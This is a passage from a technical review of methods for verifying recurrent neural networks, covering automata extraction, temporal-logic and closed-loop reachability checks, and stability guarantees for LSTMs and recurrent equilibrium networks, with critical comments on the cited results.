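They also trained seven networks to recognise chains of contacts between people, like those an infection might follow, using records from schools, workplaces and elsewhere. The rule was that each link in an accepted chain must join two people who had met. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data, but all of them broke the rule. Alternating between learning and checking found a violation only two people long in every network, in 0.41 seconds on average. Random testing was about as fast, but the violations it found averaged 13 people, which makes the wrong link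 harder to identify.

### Checking robustness the same way

The sequences within a fixed number of edits of a given word also form a regular language, so the same method can test local robustness.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues tried this on two simple artificial languages, a communication protocol and a model of a web shop. For the last two, the only edits inserted a dummy symbol that should have no effect. All the networks passed. On the artificial languages, the method took 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 24 for random testing. On the protocol and the web shop, its time stayed at roughly 10 to 20 seconds, while random testing took longer for longer words.

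As written, though, the paper's definition of robustness is too weak for long words. It limits the probability that a sequence drawn from all possible sequences is both close to the given word and mislabelled. For a word of 50 letters from a two-letter alphabet, about 2.4 million of the 2⁵⁰ possible words lie within five substitutions. A random sequence is so unlikely to be one of them that the limit of 0.01 would hold even if the network mislabelled them all. The guarantee would be useful only if the random sequences were drawn from near the given word, as they were in the random tests used for comparison. Even then, it would be much weaker than the certificates for edited text, which cover every permitted edit.

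### System logs, web sessions and DNA

Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, learn a finite-state machine for only the violations, the sequences that the network accepts and the rule forbids. If the learned machine accepts nothing, the rule holds with a statistical guarantee. If it accepts anything, the network certainly breaks the rule, because L* creates an accepting state only after it has found a real violation. The approach, which the group introduced in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, needs only a program that checks whether a sequence obeys the rule, so the rule need not be a finite-state machine.

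The i-th comparison uses (i·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε random samples, where 1 − δ is the confidence. The table shows the tests with the smallest ε for each rule. Sample sizes and times are averages over five runs.

| Network's task | Rule for accepted sequences | Result | ε | Confidence | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System logs | No message types missing from the normal training logs | Broken | 0.001 | 99.9% | 12,037 | 456 s |
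| System logs | At most five messages of types 4 and 21 together | Passed | 0.001 | 99.9% | 8,295 | 254 s |
| Web shop | No purchase with an empty cart | Broken | 0.0001 | 99% | 94,573 | 191 s |
| Web shop | No two purchase clicks in a row | Broken | 0.0001 | 99% | 87,641 | 250 s |
| Cruise control | Accelerate before each braking | Passed | 0.0001 | 99% | 66,847 | 0.5 s |
| DNA | Contains a TATA-box | Passed | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 105,967 | 868 s |

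The log classifier looks for anomalies in Hadoop, a system for storing data across many computers. Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM on 4,856 normal logs to predict each message from the earlier ones. The classifier accepts a log as normal if its predicted probability is above 2 × 10⁻⁷. It never accepted an anomalous log in a test on 33,600 logs, but the check found a violation of the first rule within 1.3 seconds on average. The learned machine showed that the classifier accepts some logs whose first or second message is of a type that never occurs in normal training logs.

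The fixed threshold may be part of the reason. A log's probability is the product of its messages' probabilities. Two messages with a probability of 0.001 each give 10⁻⁶, which passes, but ten messages with a probability of 0.2 each give about 10⁻⁷, which fails.

The second log rule in the table is an interpretation. Mayr and colleagues word the rule as a requirement to accept every log with at most five messages of types 4 and 21. That wording contradicts the first rule, since a log with no such messages may contain a forbidden type. The table's version fits their formula for the check.

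Passing that version may be only weak evidence that the network applies the rule. If logs had ten messages and all 29 types were equally likely, only about 18 in a million would contain more than five messages of type 4 or 21. A sample of 8,295 would probably include none, so the network could pass even if it accepted every such log. Drawing samples from logs that break the rule would be a more informative test.

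For the web shop, Mayr and colleagues added forbidden sessions to the training data to see whether the check would expose them. The network scored 100% on 16,000 test sessions, but the check found violations of both rules. In one violation, a user opens a session, lists the products and buys the contents of an empty cart.

### When extraction fails

L* is certain to finish only if the sequences the network accepts form a regular language. Checking whether brackets match, for example, requires counting how many are open. A machine with ten states that reads 11 opening brackets must enter some state twice. From those two points it gives the same answer to whatever follows, although the two sequences need different numbers of closing brackets. An LSTM can learn to count much further, so L* may keep adding states without ever matching the network.

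Mayr and colleagues therefore limit the number of states and calculate a larger error bound if the machine still disagrees with the network. This bound can be too large to be useful. For a network trained on two kinds of brackets, they asked for an error of at most 0.005%, but the average bound for the extracted machines was 16%.

Learning only the violations also gave inconsistent results on this network. At each setting, at least three of the five runs finished within the time limit, but only one of these found that the network broke the bracket rules, and the rest wrongly passed it.

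Even if extraction finishes, a result about the machine may not apply to the network. Several machines extracted from the cruise-control network broke the rule, but the network rejected every sequence offered as evidence. Mayr and colleagues then generated two million more sequences for each of these machines and found no real violation. A machine may also obey a rule that the network breaks on sequences the learner never tried.

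Learning only the violations can avoid some of this difficulty. Every attempt to extract a complete machine from the DNA network ran out of time. The check in the table succeeded because it found no violations, so it only had to learn a machine that accepts nothing, which needs just one state.

### Temporal logic

The methods above work with a finite set of symbols, but many inputs, such as sensor readings, are continuous. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, write rules about such inputs in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". One of their rules is that the network chooses the second class if the input never falls from one step to the next.

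With a fixed number of steps, each rule can be written as linear inequalities. Over three steps, "always x > 0" means x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0 and x₃ > 0, while "eventually x > 0" replaces each "and" with "or". The permitted inputs therefore form one or more flat-sided regions (polyhedra).

Like the exact star method, the verifier splits these polyhedra wherever a ReLU input crosses zero. It can also enclose complicated ones in larger polyhedra with fewer corners. If the result includes forbidden outputs, the verifier works backwards to check whether a permitted input can produce one of them.

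If the rule fails, Liang and colleagues also estimate how often it holds. They sample points from a box around the outputs, discard those that no permitted input can produce, and count how many of the rest obey the rule. The result is a share of the output region, which can differ greatly from the share of inputs. Take

y = ReLU(x) + 9·ReLU(x − 0.9)

with x between 0 and 1. The output stays at or below 0.9 for 90% of inputs, but the last tenth of the inputs stretches over outputs from 0.9 to 1.9. The rule "y is at most 0.9" therefore holds for only 47% of the output range.

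Liang and colleagues tested the method on five small networks with random weights and sequences of three or six steps. The rule about inputs that never fall was false because it held for just 17% of the output region. A second rule, that the network chooses the second class if the first input is no larger than the second, was true. Each of these checks took less than half a second, but the networks had at most six hidden units. On a larger network, enclosing the polyhedra reduced the time from about 14 seconds to just over one second.

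Sampling alone is another option. *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques* (2020) reports that checking properties of single states usually requires exploring only a small fraction of a network's model, but checking temporal properties can require exploring up to 20% of the computations.

### Replacing a policy network with a finite-state controller

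Extraction is more useful if the extracted machine replaces the network. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) does this for networks that choose actions based on partial observations of their environment. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) models such a problem by listing the environment's possible states, what the agent observes in each, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

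Memory matters because different states can look the same. In one example from the paper, three states look identical, and the agent must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A memoryless controller that always moves up succeeds with probability one third. A controller with two memory states that alternates between moving up and down meets the requirement.

To extract a controller, Carr and colleagues insert a small network that converts the hidden state into a few numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. Three numbers allow at most 27 memory states. They run the modified network in simulation and record how its memory changes after each action and observation. They then combine the resulting controller with the POMDP, which gives a system with known probabilities. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can calculate how likely this system is to meet the requirement.

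If the probability is too low, the procedure examines the controller's choices in the states that cause the failure. Nearly random choices suggest that the network needs more training there. If the choices are clear but wrong, the procedure allows more memory states.

In the largest test, an agent had to reach a target while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. The model had 160,000 states, and the extracted controller needed nine memory states to succeed with probability 0.98. The whole process took over two hours. A conventional solver ran out of memory on a version with 625 states.

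Carr and colleagues report that their controllers came within 2% of the optimum, but on smaller problems the gap was sometimes larger. In one maze, their controller had an expected cost of 13.29, compared with 12.04 for a conventional solver. On one grid, the expected costs were 5.91 and 5.42, respectively.

As with smoothing, the guarantee doesn't cover the original network. The calculated probability also assumes that the POMDP is accurate. If real obstacles move differently from those in the model, the true probability of success may be lower than 0.98.

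An earlier version of the method, *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), used a memory structure designed by hand for each problem. In the largest maze, its expected cost was 100, compared with 23 for automatic extraction. The group's 2021 journal paper, *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, also combines training with automatic extraction.

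Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues propose two further ways to extract controllers in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One applies Alergia, an existing algorithm that learns machines from recorded sequences, to the network's observations and actions. The other trains a recurrent network whose hidden state is encoded for extraction. Both fit the controller to the original network's decisions on sampled runs, so it may act differently in situations missing from those runs. Checking the controller against the model can show whether those differences break the requirement.

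## How is a recurrent controller checked together with the system it steers?

A model checker can verify an extracted finite-state controller when the environment also has a finite number of states. But the position and velocity of a pendulum or cart vary continuously, and the trained network usually steers it directly instead of being replaced by a simpler controller. The proof then has to cover the closed loop, which consists of the controller and the system it steers (the "plant" in control engineering).

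At each step t, the controller reads the plant's state xₜ, updates its memory mₜ and outputs a command uₜ, which moves the plant to its next state:

(uₜ, mₜ) = controller(xₜ, mₜ₋₁)

xₜ₊₁ = plant(xₜ, uₜ)

The loop is safe for T steps if, for every starting state x₁ in a given set, none of the states x₁, …, x_T is unsafe.

### Why checking the controller alone is not enough

A controller is locally robust if small changes to its inputs don't change its decision, but this doesn't guarantee that the system it steers stays safe. For example, a controller that always pushes a cart left is robust, but it will drive the cart off the end of its track.

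Checking the two parts separately can also make a safe loop look unsafe. Take a plant whose state is a single number, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, and the controller uₜ = −0.5·xₜ, with x₁ between −1 and 1. The command always opposes the state, so the state halves at each step and is within 1/32 of zero after five steps. But suppose a verifier records only that u₁ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It must then allow x₁ = 1 together with u₁ = 0.5, so its range for x₂ is −1.5 to 1.5. This range grows by half at every step and reaches about −7.6 to 7.6 after five. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, calls this a fundamental challenge of closed loops, because looseness in the bounds on a network's outputs compounds when those outputs affect its next inputs.

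A controller's memory makes the problem harder because the verifier has to track the memory and the plant's state together. Two runs can reach the same plant state with different memories and so receive different commands. If a controller reads only the current state, the verifier can compute the possible plant states after one step and start the next step from those states alone. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a method of this kind. It bounds the command at the start of each control interval, then computes where the plant can go while the command stays constant.

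### Deciding properties with a solver

RNSVerify, the unrolling tool mentioned earlier, was designed for closed loops. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues present it in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019) as the first method for verifying agents based on recurrent networks. The agent's network must use ReLU, and linear inequalities must describe, at least approximately, what the agent observes and how its environment changes.

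RNSVerify checks properties in a simple temporal logic with a limit on the number of steps. If C and D are linear conditions on the environment's state, or several such conditions joined by "or", a property can take one of two forms:

- C holds after exactly k steps.
- D holds within k steps, and C holds at every step until then.

To prove that a cart stays within one metre of the centre for ten steps, a user would check after each step that its position is at most 1 and, separately, that it is at least −1. This takes 20 queries.

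For a property of the form "C holds after k steps", RNSVerify writes constraints for what the agent observes at each step, what its unrolled network computes and how the environment responds. It then adds the negation of C and uses a solver to check whether all the constraints can hold at once. Any solution is a run that violates the property. If there is no solution, the property holds for every permitted starting state.

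For the "until" form, RNSVerify goes through the steps in order and considers only runs that have not yet reached D. If no such runs remain, the property holds. If any such run breaks C, or has still not reached D at the limit, the property fails.

The only nonlinear part of the network is ReLU. For y = ReLU(x), with x between a negative number l and a positive number u, the standard encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

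y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ x − l·(1 − δ)

With δ = 1, these inequalities force y to equal x, which is possible only if x is at least zero. With δ = 0, they force y to be zero, which is possible only if x is at most zero. The encoding is therefore exact. If δ could take any value between 0 and 1, the same inequalities would describe the triangle from the approximate star method. Finding an answer with binary variables can be slow, because n of them have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

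### Two ways to unroll the controller

An unrolled network receives all its observations at the first layer but doesn't use the third one, for example, until the third copy of the recurrent layer. The earlier copies have to pass it along. Akintunde and colleagues compare two ways to do this:

- **Input on start** multiplies every observation by the input weights immediately and passes the results along.
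- **Input on demand** passes the raw observations along and multiplies each one when the network needs it.

Input on start and input on demand give the same outputs, but input on demand creates a smaller problem. In the experiment, each observation consists of two numbers and the network has 16 hidden units, so input on start carries 16 numbers for each waiting observation, while input on demand carries two. For eight steps, the complete problem had 11,130 variables with input on start and 4,970 with input on demand.

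The agent's task was to keep a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right with a fixed force. The pendulum started up to 2.8 degrees right of vertical, moving right at up to 0.3 radians per second. The property to verify was that after n steps, the pendulum would be no more than a given angle left of vertical. The table shows the solver's times for a limit of 18 degrees.

| Steps | Input on start | Input on demand |
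|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 s | 2.2 s |
| 5 | 20.6 s | 10.0 s |
| 6 | 74.0 s | 14.0 s |
| 7 | 54.3 s | 31.9 s |
| 8 | 693.2 s | 0.7 s |

In Akintunde and colleagues' figures, input on demand was faster from four steps on but slightly slower on some shorter queries, although they say it was faster in every case.

The drop to 0.7 seconds at eight steps probably means the property had become false, since a solver can stop at the first violation but must rule out every combination to complete a proof. With a limit of 2.6 degrees, RNSVerify found a violation at three steps, in which the agent starts with the pendulum upright and still, then pushes it left every time. If the agent keeps pushing left, the task's standard equations put the pendulum past 3.6, 6 and 18 degrees at steps 4, 5 and 8, the same steps at which the input-on-demand times drop for those limits. The longest proof was therefore probably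 for seven steps, or 0.35 seconds of motion, and proof times rose quickly up to that point. The paper's conclusion that the tool scales well with the number of steps seems too optimistic.

### Larger controllers

RNSVerify also repeats work, because at each step it adds a new unrolling from the first observation even though the constraints already include the memory from the previous step. Eight steps therefore need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer. A 2023 method by Hosseini and Lomuscio links each step's memory directly to the previous step's, so it needs only eight copies.

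Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, speed this up by first computing a range for every value. They illustrate it with a small network that reads two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

zₜ = ReLU(ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a + b) + zₜ₋₁), with z₀ = 0

z stays at zero because ReLU(b − a) is never larger than a + b. The ranges are too loose to prove this, since they show only that ReLU(b − a) is at most 1 and ReLU(a + b) is at least 0, which would allow z to grow by 1 at each step. But they do show that a + b is never negative, so the solver can replace ReLU(a + b) with a + b, which needs no binary variable, and prove the rest exactly.

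The main comparison used a simulated lunar lander in wind, steered by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units each. The property was that the lander's tilt would be below a limit after a given number of steps. These are the times for a limit of 6 degrees:

| Steps | RNSVerify | 2023 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
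| 8 | over 10,000 s | 336 s | 193 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392 s | 396 s |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain over the 2023 method at longer time limits as around an order of magnitude, but at ten steps the gain in their figures is only 3.5 to 4 times for the three limits they tested. The ranges alone settled no query beyond three steps, so longer queries still needed the solver.

Their method also covers some properties without a time limit, loops with several agents, and nested properties such as "reaches a landmark and stays there". They tested two nested properties on groups of two and four agents. One requires an agent to reach a landmark within t steps and then stay there for t more. The other requires that, at every step up to t, the agent will be at a landmark at some point in the next t steps.

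The paper reports that only the "reach and stay" property held. This cannot be right, because any run that satisfies it is at a landmark at step t and so also satisfies the other property. The two labels may have been swapped.

### Following sets of states forwards and backwards

Zhang and Xu compute the set of states that the loop can reach and then check whether it overlaps with the unsafe states. They represent these sets as hybrid zonotopes, which have the form

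all points c + G·a + H·b for which A·a + B·b = d

Here each entry of a lies between −1 and 1, each entry of b is either −1 or 1, and the other symbols are fixed vectors and matrices. For example, if a and b are single numbers, 2b + a describes two separate intervals, from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3. A single star cannot represent this set because a star has no gaps.

The main tool is the state-pair set, which contains every pair (x₁, xₜ) of a starting state and the state it leads to at step t. Suppose that x₁ lies between 0 and 4 and that one step of the loop gives x₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 1). The pairs then form a bent line from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (4, 3), which a verifier can use in both directions:

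- **Forwards:** If x₁ lies between 2 and 2.8, the matching part of the line has x₂ between 1 and 1.8. This is the forward reachable set.
- **Backwards:** If x₂ is unsafe from 2 upwards, the matching part of the line has x₁ between 3 and 4. This is the backward reachable set, which contains every starting state that leads to danger.

Either result proves that a start between 2 and 2.8 is safe for this step. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes working forwards and working backwards as the two types of reachability analysis. Zhang and Xu generally prefer to work forwards for proofs, because the set of starting states is usually much smaller than the whole range of possible states. Working backwards is useful when a proof fails, since it shows which starting states to avoid.

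In a recurrent loop, each hidden layer combines its own memory from the previous step with the new output of the layer below. A verifier that treated the two as independent would mix values from different starting states. Zhang and Xu write both in terms of the same variables, so every combination comes from a single starting state.

They describe this as avoiding unrolling because it doesn't build a larger network, but the set's description still grows from step to step. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations.

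### Limiting the binary variables

When a user limits the number of binary variables, the method keeps only some ReLUs exact and encloses the graph of each of the others in a triangle. It ranks the ReLUs from all layers and steps together by the triangle's area, −l·u/2, where l and u are the ends of the ReLU's input range, and keeps those with the largest areas exact. The area is 1.5 for a range from −1 to 3, but only 0.0018 for a range from −0.04 to 0.09.

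With a limit of zero, the method would have to use a triangle for the ReLU in the example, which puts x₂ below 0.75·x₁ instead of on the bent line. A start between 2 and 2.8 could then give an x₂ between 1 and 2.1. This range overlaps the unsafe region, so the proof would fail even though the loop is safe.

Raising the limit never makes the computed set larger, and the set is exact once every ReLU has a binary variable. The area is only a rough guide to which ReLUs matter most, because it doesn't account for the weights that later layers apply to the error or the number of steps over which the error can grow. Zhang and Xu note that their method would also work with other rankings.

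### The two-cart example

The main test uses two carts with springs and dampers. The state consists of two positions and two velocities, and the controller applies a force to each cart every 0.1 seconds. A recurrent network with 4 memory units models the carts. Another with 8 units imitates a model predictive controller, which chooses each command by optimising the carts' predicted motion over the next few steps.

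The first cart started between −1.5 and −1, the second between 0.5 and 1, and both had velocities between 0.25 and 0.5. Zhang and Xu computed the reachable sets up to step 5. Since step 1 is the starting state, this covers 0.4 seconds.

| Step | ReLUs whose input could have either sign |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 |

A limit of nine binary variables therefore gives exact sets at every step. At step 5, these variables have up to 2⁹ = 512 combinations, compared with four for a limit of two. The lower limit gave larger sets that contained the exact ones, as the theory requires. Zhang and Xu report no computing times, so it is unclear how much time the lower limit saves.

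In a smaller test, a single network with ten hidden units represented a whole control loop, in which a predictive controller sets an object's acceleration. Zhang and Xu tried five limits, and the computed set at step 5 shrank as the limit rose.

They also used the two carts to demonstrate backward reachability. They chose a small unsafe region near the centre and found the permitted starting states from which the loop reaches it at step 5. The example therefore identifies starting states that lead to a safety violation, rather than proving that the loop is safe.

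### From the learned plant to the real one

These results apply to the network that stands in for the carts, which the violations suggest may differ a lot from the real carts. The first cart starts at −1 or further left and has to reach at least −0.1 within 0.4 seconds, which requires an average velocity of at least 2.25. Its velocity is at most 0.5 at the start and has to be at most 0.12 on arrival, so it would have to accelerate and brake very hard.

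The way the paper connects the two networks may explain this. In its equations, the learned plant receives only the forces, and its memory starts at zero. If the controller chooses the same forces for two starting states, the plant's prediction for step 2 is therefore the same, even if the carts are in different places. Simulating the carts' known equations from the same starting states would show whether the violations are real.

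To apply a proof to the real plant, one needs a bound on the modelling error. Suppose the learned plant's prediction is wrong by at most e at each step, and the loop multiplies any existing difference in state or memory by at most L. After k steps, the real and predicted states differ by at most

e·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

If e is 0.01 and L is 1.5, the bound is 0.08 after four steps but about 66 after twenty. If L is 0.5, it never exceeds 0.02. The proof carries over if the computed sets stay further from every unsafe state than this bound.

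Another option is to include the error in the loop by letting the next state be anything within e of the prediction. Hosseini and colleagues already allow an environment to have several possible next states, so their framework could include this. Either way, e has to bound the error for every state and command that can occur, so the largest error in a set of test runs isn't enough.

The solver-based results need the same correction. Akintunde and colleagues replaced the pendulum's equations with a ReLU network, and Hosseini and colleagues approximated the nonlinear equations of their tasks with linear pieces. Using more pieces would reduce the error but add binary variables.

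A violation is easier to confirm than a proof because you can replay it. RNSVerify's three-step violation ended with the pendulum 0.046 radians to the left, and the task's standard equations give the same angle.

Even if the plant model is accurate, the two-cart analysis applies only when the controller has just started, because it assumes an empty memory. Repeating it every 0.4 seconds would not give a longer guarantee, since the memory would no longer be empty. To join two short proofs, the verifier would have to show that every combination of plant state and memory possible at the end of the first is among the starting combinations covered by the second.

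### Controllers with gates

There seem to be no published deterministic proofs for closed loops with LSTM or GRU controllers. The exact methods above depend on ReLU being piecewise linear, which the gates in these controllers are not. Hosseini and colleagues say their formulation could accommodate LSTMs, but tested it only on plain recurrent networks.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents a statistical check of single decisions made by GRUs. For a given position in a grid, the method draws random memory vectors and uses a trained classifier to keep those the agent could have there. It then counts how often the remaining vectors make the agent choose a forbidden move, such as stepping into an obstacle.

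On a grid of 8 × 8 cells, the sampling method estimated the average share of forbidden moves at 13.4% in 0.02 seconds, with a stated error of at most 1.05 percentage points at 99% confidence. A version of POPQORN adapted to the task took over 17 minutes and gave 13.0%. On a 16 × 16 grid, the adapted POPQORN timed out after 45 minutes, while the sampling method estimated 0.8%.

The classifier greatly affects the estimate. Without it, the estimated share on the 8 × 8 grid was 21%, because the sample included many memories that the agent would never have. Most accepted vectors are still not real memories. In a finite grid, only finitely many different memories are possible after a given number of steps, so a random vector will almost never match one exactly. The classifier accepts vectors that resemble recorded memories, and the percentages describe this larger region.

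They also don't give the risk for a whole run. If each decision had a 1% chance of causing a collision, independently of the others, a run of 50 decisions would have a 39% chance of at least one.

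## Can a recurrent model be proved stable for all time?

The closed-loop proofs described so far cover a limited number of steps, often less than a second of motion. A chemical plant runs for months, so control engineers often ask for stability, a guarantee without a time limit. In a stable system, the effect of a disturbance dies out after the disturbance ends, and a small disturbance that never ends has only a limited effect.

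### Two kinds of stability

Incremental input-to-state stability compares two runs of the same network:

‖s₁(t) − s₂(t)‖ ≤ β(‖s₁(0) − s₂(0)‖, t) + γ(largest difference between the inputs so far)

Here s is the network's state, which is everything it stores, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. β depends on how far apart the two runs start and shrinks to zero over time. γ is zero if the inputs are identical and grows with the difference between them. Ordinary input-to-state stability (ISS) has the same form, but it replaces the second run with a network at rest, with zero state and inputs. It therefore limits the size of the state rather than the distance between two runs.

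A network can have the ordinary property without the incremental one. Take

hₜ = tanh(2·xₜ·hₜ₋₁)

with inputs between −1 and 1. The state never leaves the range from −1 to 1, and it at least halves at every step if the inputs stay below 0.25 in size, so the network is input-to-state stable. But if every input is 1, a run that starts at 0.1 settles near 0.96 and a run that starts at −0.1 settles near −0.96. The two runs never come together.

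Incremental stability matters for model predictive control because the controller can often only estimate the correct starting state for its learned model of the plant. *Model predictive control design for dynamical systems learned by Long Short-Term Memory* (2019) explains that this form of stability makes the effect of a wrong starting state vanish and keeps the distance between runs with different inputs bounded.

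### A bound for sequences of any length

The simplest proof applies to the plain network hₜ = φ(W·hₜ₋₁ + U·xₜ + b), where the slope of φ is always in [0, 1], as with ReLU and tanh. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Suppose W has norm 0.8, U has norm 0.5, and two runs start from the same state with inputs that differ by at most 0.1 at each step.

Let dₜ be the distance between the two hidden states after step t. Multiplying by W leaves at most 0.8·dₜ₋₁ of the old difference, and the new inputs add at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The offset b is the same in both runs, so it cancels. Applying φ cannot increase the distance, because its slope is at most 1. Therefore

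dₜ ≤ 0.8·dₜ₋₁ + 0.05

The limits for the first four steps are 0.05, 0.09, 0.122 and 0.148. They approach 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25 but never exceed it, because if dₜ₋₁ is at most 0.25, then dₜ is at most 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.25. So "the distance is at most 0.25" is an invariant, and its limit doesn't rise with time, unlike the limits that RnnVerify uses. Checking it requires only the two norms, so the work doesn't grow with the number of steps.

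If the disturbance stops, the distance shrinks by at least 20% per step, so it falls from 0.25 to below 0.01 within 15 steps. But the network also loses useful information at this rate. If two input sequences differ at only one step, at most about 1% of the resulting difference in hidden state remains 20 steps later.

The limit would rise by 0.05 at every step if the norm of W were exactly 1, and would grow exponentially if the norm were larger.

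### A condition on the weights of an LSTM

For LSTMs, *LSTM Neural Networks* (Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a test for ordinary ISS that uses only the weights and offsets. The test assumes inputs between −1 and 1. The entries of the hidden state always lie in that range too, so the number entering a gate is at most the sum of the absolute values of the weights and offset in one row of the gate's matrices. The sigmoid of the largest such sum is an upper limit for the gate.

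Let f̄, ī and ō be these limits for the forget, input and output gates. Let U_c be the matrix that the candidate applies to the old hidden state, and ‖U_c‖₁ the largest sum of absolute values in any of its columns. The LSTM is input-to-state stable if

(1 + ō)·f̄ < 1 and (1 + ō)·ī·‖U_c‖₁ < 1

The proof adds up the absolute values of all entries in the cell state and the hidden state. In one step, the cell state keeps at most a fraction f̄ of its old total and gains, through the candidate, at most ī·‖U_c‖₁ times the old hidden total, plus a contribution from the input and the candidate's offset. The new hidden total is at most ō times the new cell total, so the combined total is at most 1 + ō times the new cell total. If (1 + ō)·f̄ and (1 + ō)·ī·‖U_c‖₁ are both below 1, the combined total shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step, apart from what the input and the offset add. In a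 network with several layers, each layer must meet this condition.

This is a severe restriction, because LSTMs owe much of their success to forget gates that can stay close to 1. The row sums are never negative, so ō is at least 0.5, and the first condition then requires f̄ to be below two thirds. The cell state must therefore lose more than a third of any stored number at each step, and less than 2% remains after ten steps.

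An LSTM with bounded inputs has a bounded state even if it fails the test, because f̄ is always below 1. If f̄ and ī are both 0.9, a cell entry that starts between −9 and 9 stays there. Passing the test also guarantees that the limit shrinks towards zero along with the inputs and the candidate's offset. Bonassi and colleagues also say that under ISS the starting state's effect on the output vanishes, but the definition alone doesn't guarantee this, as the tanh example shows.

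### Estimating the range of outputs from samples

ISS also gives a numerical limit on the outputs, but Bonassi and colleagues warn that it may be much too wide. They therefore estimate the range with the scenario approach, a statistical method from control theory:

1. Draw N random starting states and input sequences.
2. Run the network on each one.
3. Record the largest output that occurs in any run.

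With confidence 1 − β, another random run will exceed this value with probability at most ε, provided that

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1)

Here β is a chosen number, not the function in the definition of stability. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, N is 2,964. This formula is a special case of a general one for problems with several unknowns. With one unknown, the earlier argument for random tests of sequence rules gives the same guarantee with 1,375 runs, because 0.99¹³⁷⁵ is just below 10⁻⁶.

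The case study is a simulated tank in which an alkaline stream neutralises an acid. An LSTM with five cells predicts the pH from the flow of alkali, using a reading every ten seconds. Bonassi and colleagues imposed the two stability conditions as constraints during training on 4,400 samples. On 2,250 further samples, the network achieved a fit of 98%, meaning that its error was 2% of the size of the signal. They did not train an unconstrained LSTM for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether the constraints reduced accuracy.

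For the safety check, they drew flows that change in random steps over 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours). They repeated this for ten limits on step size, with both the LSTM and the simulated tank. The largest outputs of the two were almost the same, about 1 on the normalised scale. The network therefore rarely predicts a pH that the tank could not reach.

This guarantee is weaker than a proof of stability. It covers runs of 2,000 steps, not all time, and allows one run in a hundred to exceed the limit. It also applies only to flows drawn the same way, and a controller that adjusts the flow in response to the pH may produce quite different flows.

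### Models that are stable by construction

Constraints like those in the pH study make training harder, because the optimiser has to check them as it changes the weights. It is simpler to write the network so that it is stable for every setting of its trainable numbers. For a network with a single recurrent weight w, one could train an unrestricted number v and set w = tanh(v), which keeps w between −1 and 1.

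Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, do the same with matrices. Their network, the REN, updates its state xₜ from an input uₜ in two stages:

wₜ = σ(D·wₜ + C·xₜ + E·uₜ + b)

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·wₜ + F·uₜ + c

In these formulas, σ can be any of the usual activation functions. The vector wₜ appears on both sides of the first equation, so the network has to solve for it at each step. In the acyclic version, each entry of wₜ depends only on earlier entries, so the network can compute them in order.

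Training adjusts a free matrix X, along with some other free numbers. The matrix XᵀX plus a small multiple of the identity is always positive definite, the matrix equivalent of a positive number. Fixed formulas convert it into weights that satisfy a stability inequality, so standard training algorithms work without further checks. The tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) gives this inequality and notes that it also guarantees a solution for wₜ.

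The resulting models are contracting, meaning that the gap between two runs with the same inputs shrinks at least as fast as K·αᵗ, for some α below 1. A designer can also set a limit on sensitivity, the factor by which the network can magnify a difference between two input sequences.

Revay and colleagues tested RENs on measurements from an F-16 fighter jet vibrated by a shaker on its wing. The models had to predict the readings of three accelerometers. Each model had about 118,000 parameters. The table shows each acyclic REN's error as a percentage of the size of the signal, and the highest sensitivity a search program could find.

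| Guaranteed limit on sensitivity | Highest sensitivity found | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 16.2% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |

Guaranteeing stability alone did not visibly reduce accuracy, since the REN without a limit on sensitivity was slightly more accurate than an LSTM of the same size. Lowering the sensitivity limit to 10 almost doubled the error but made the model much less fragile. The search found small disturbances that a plain recurrent network magnified 980 times and the LSTM 290 times. The guaranteed limits are also fairly tight at the low end, where the search found a magnification of 8.8 against a limit of 10.

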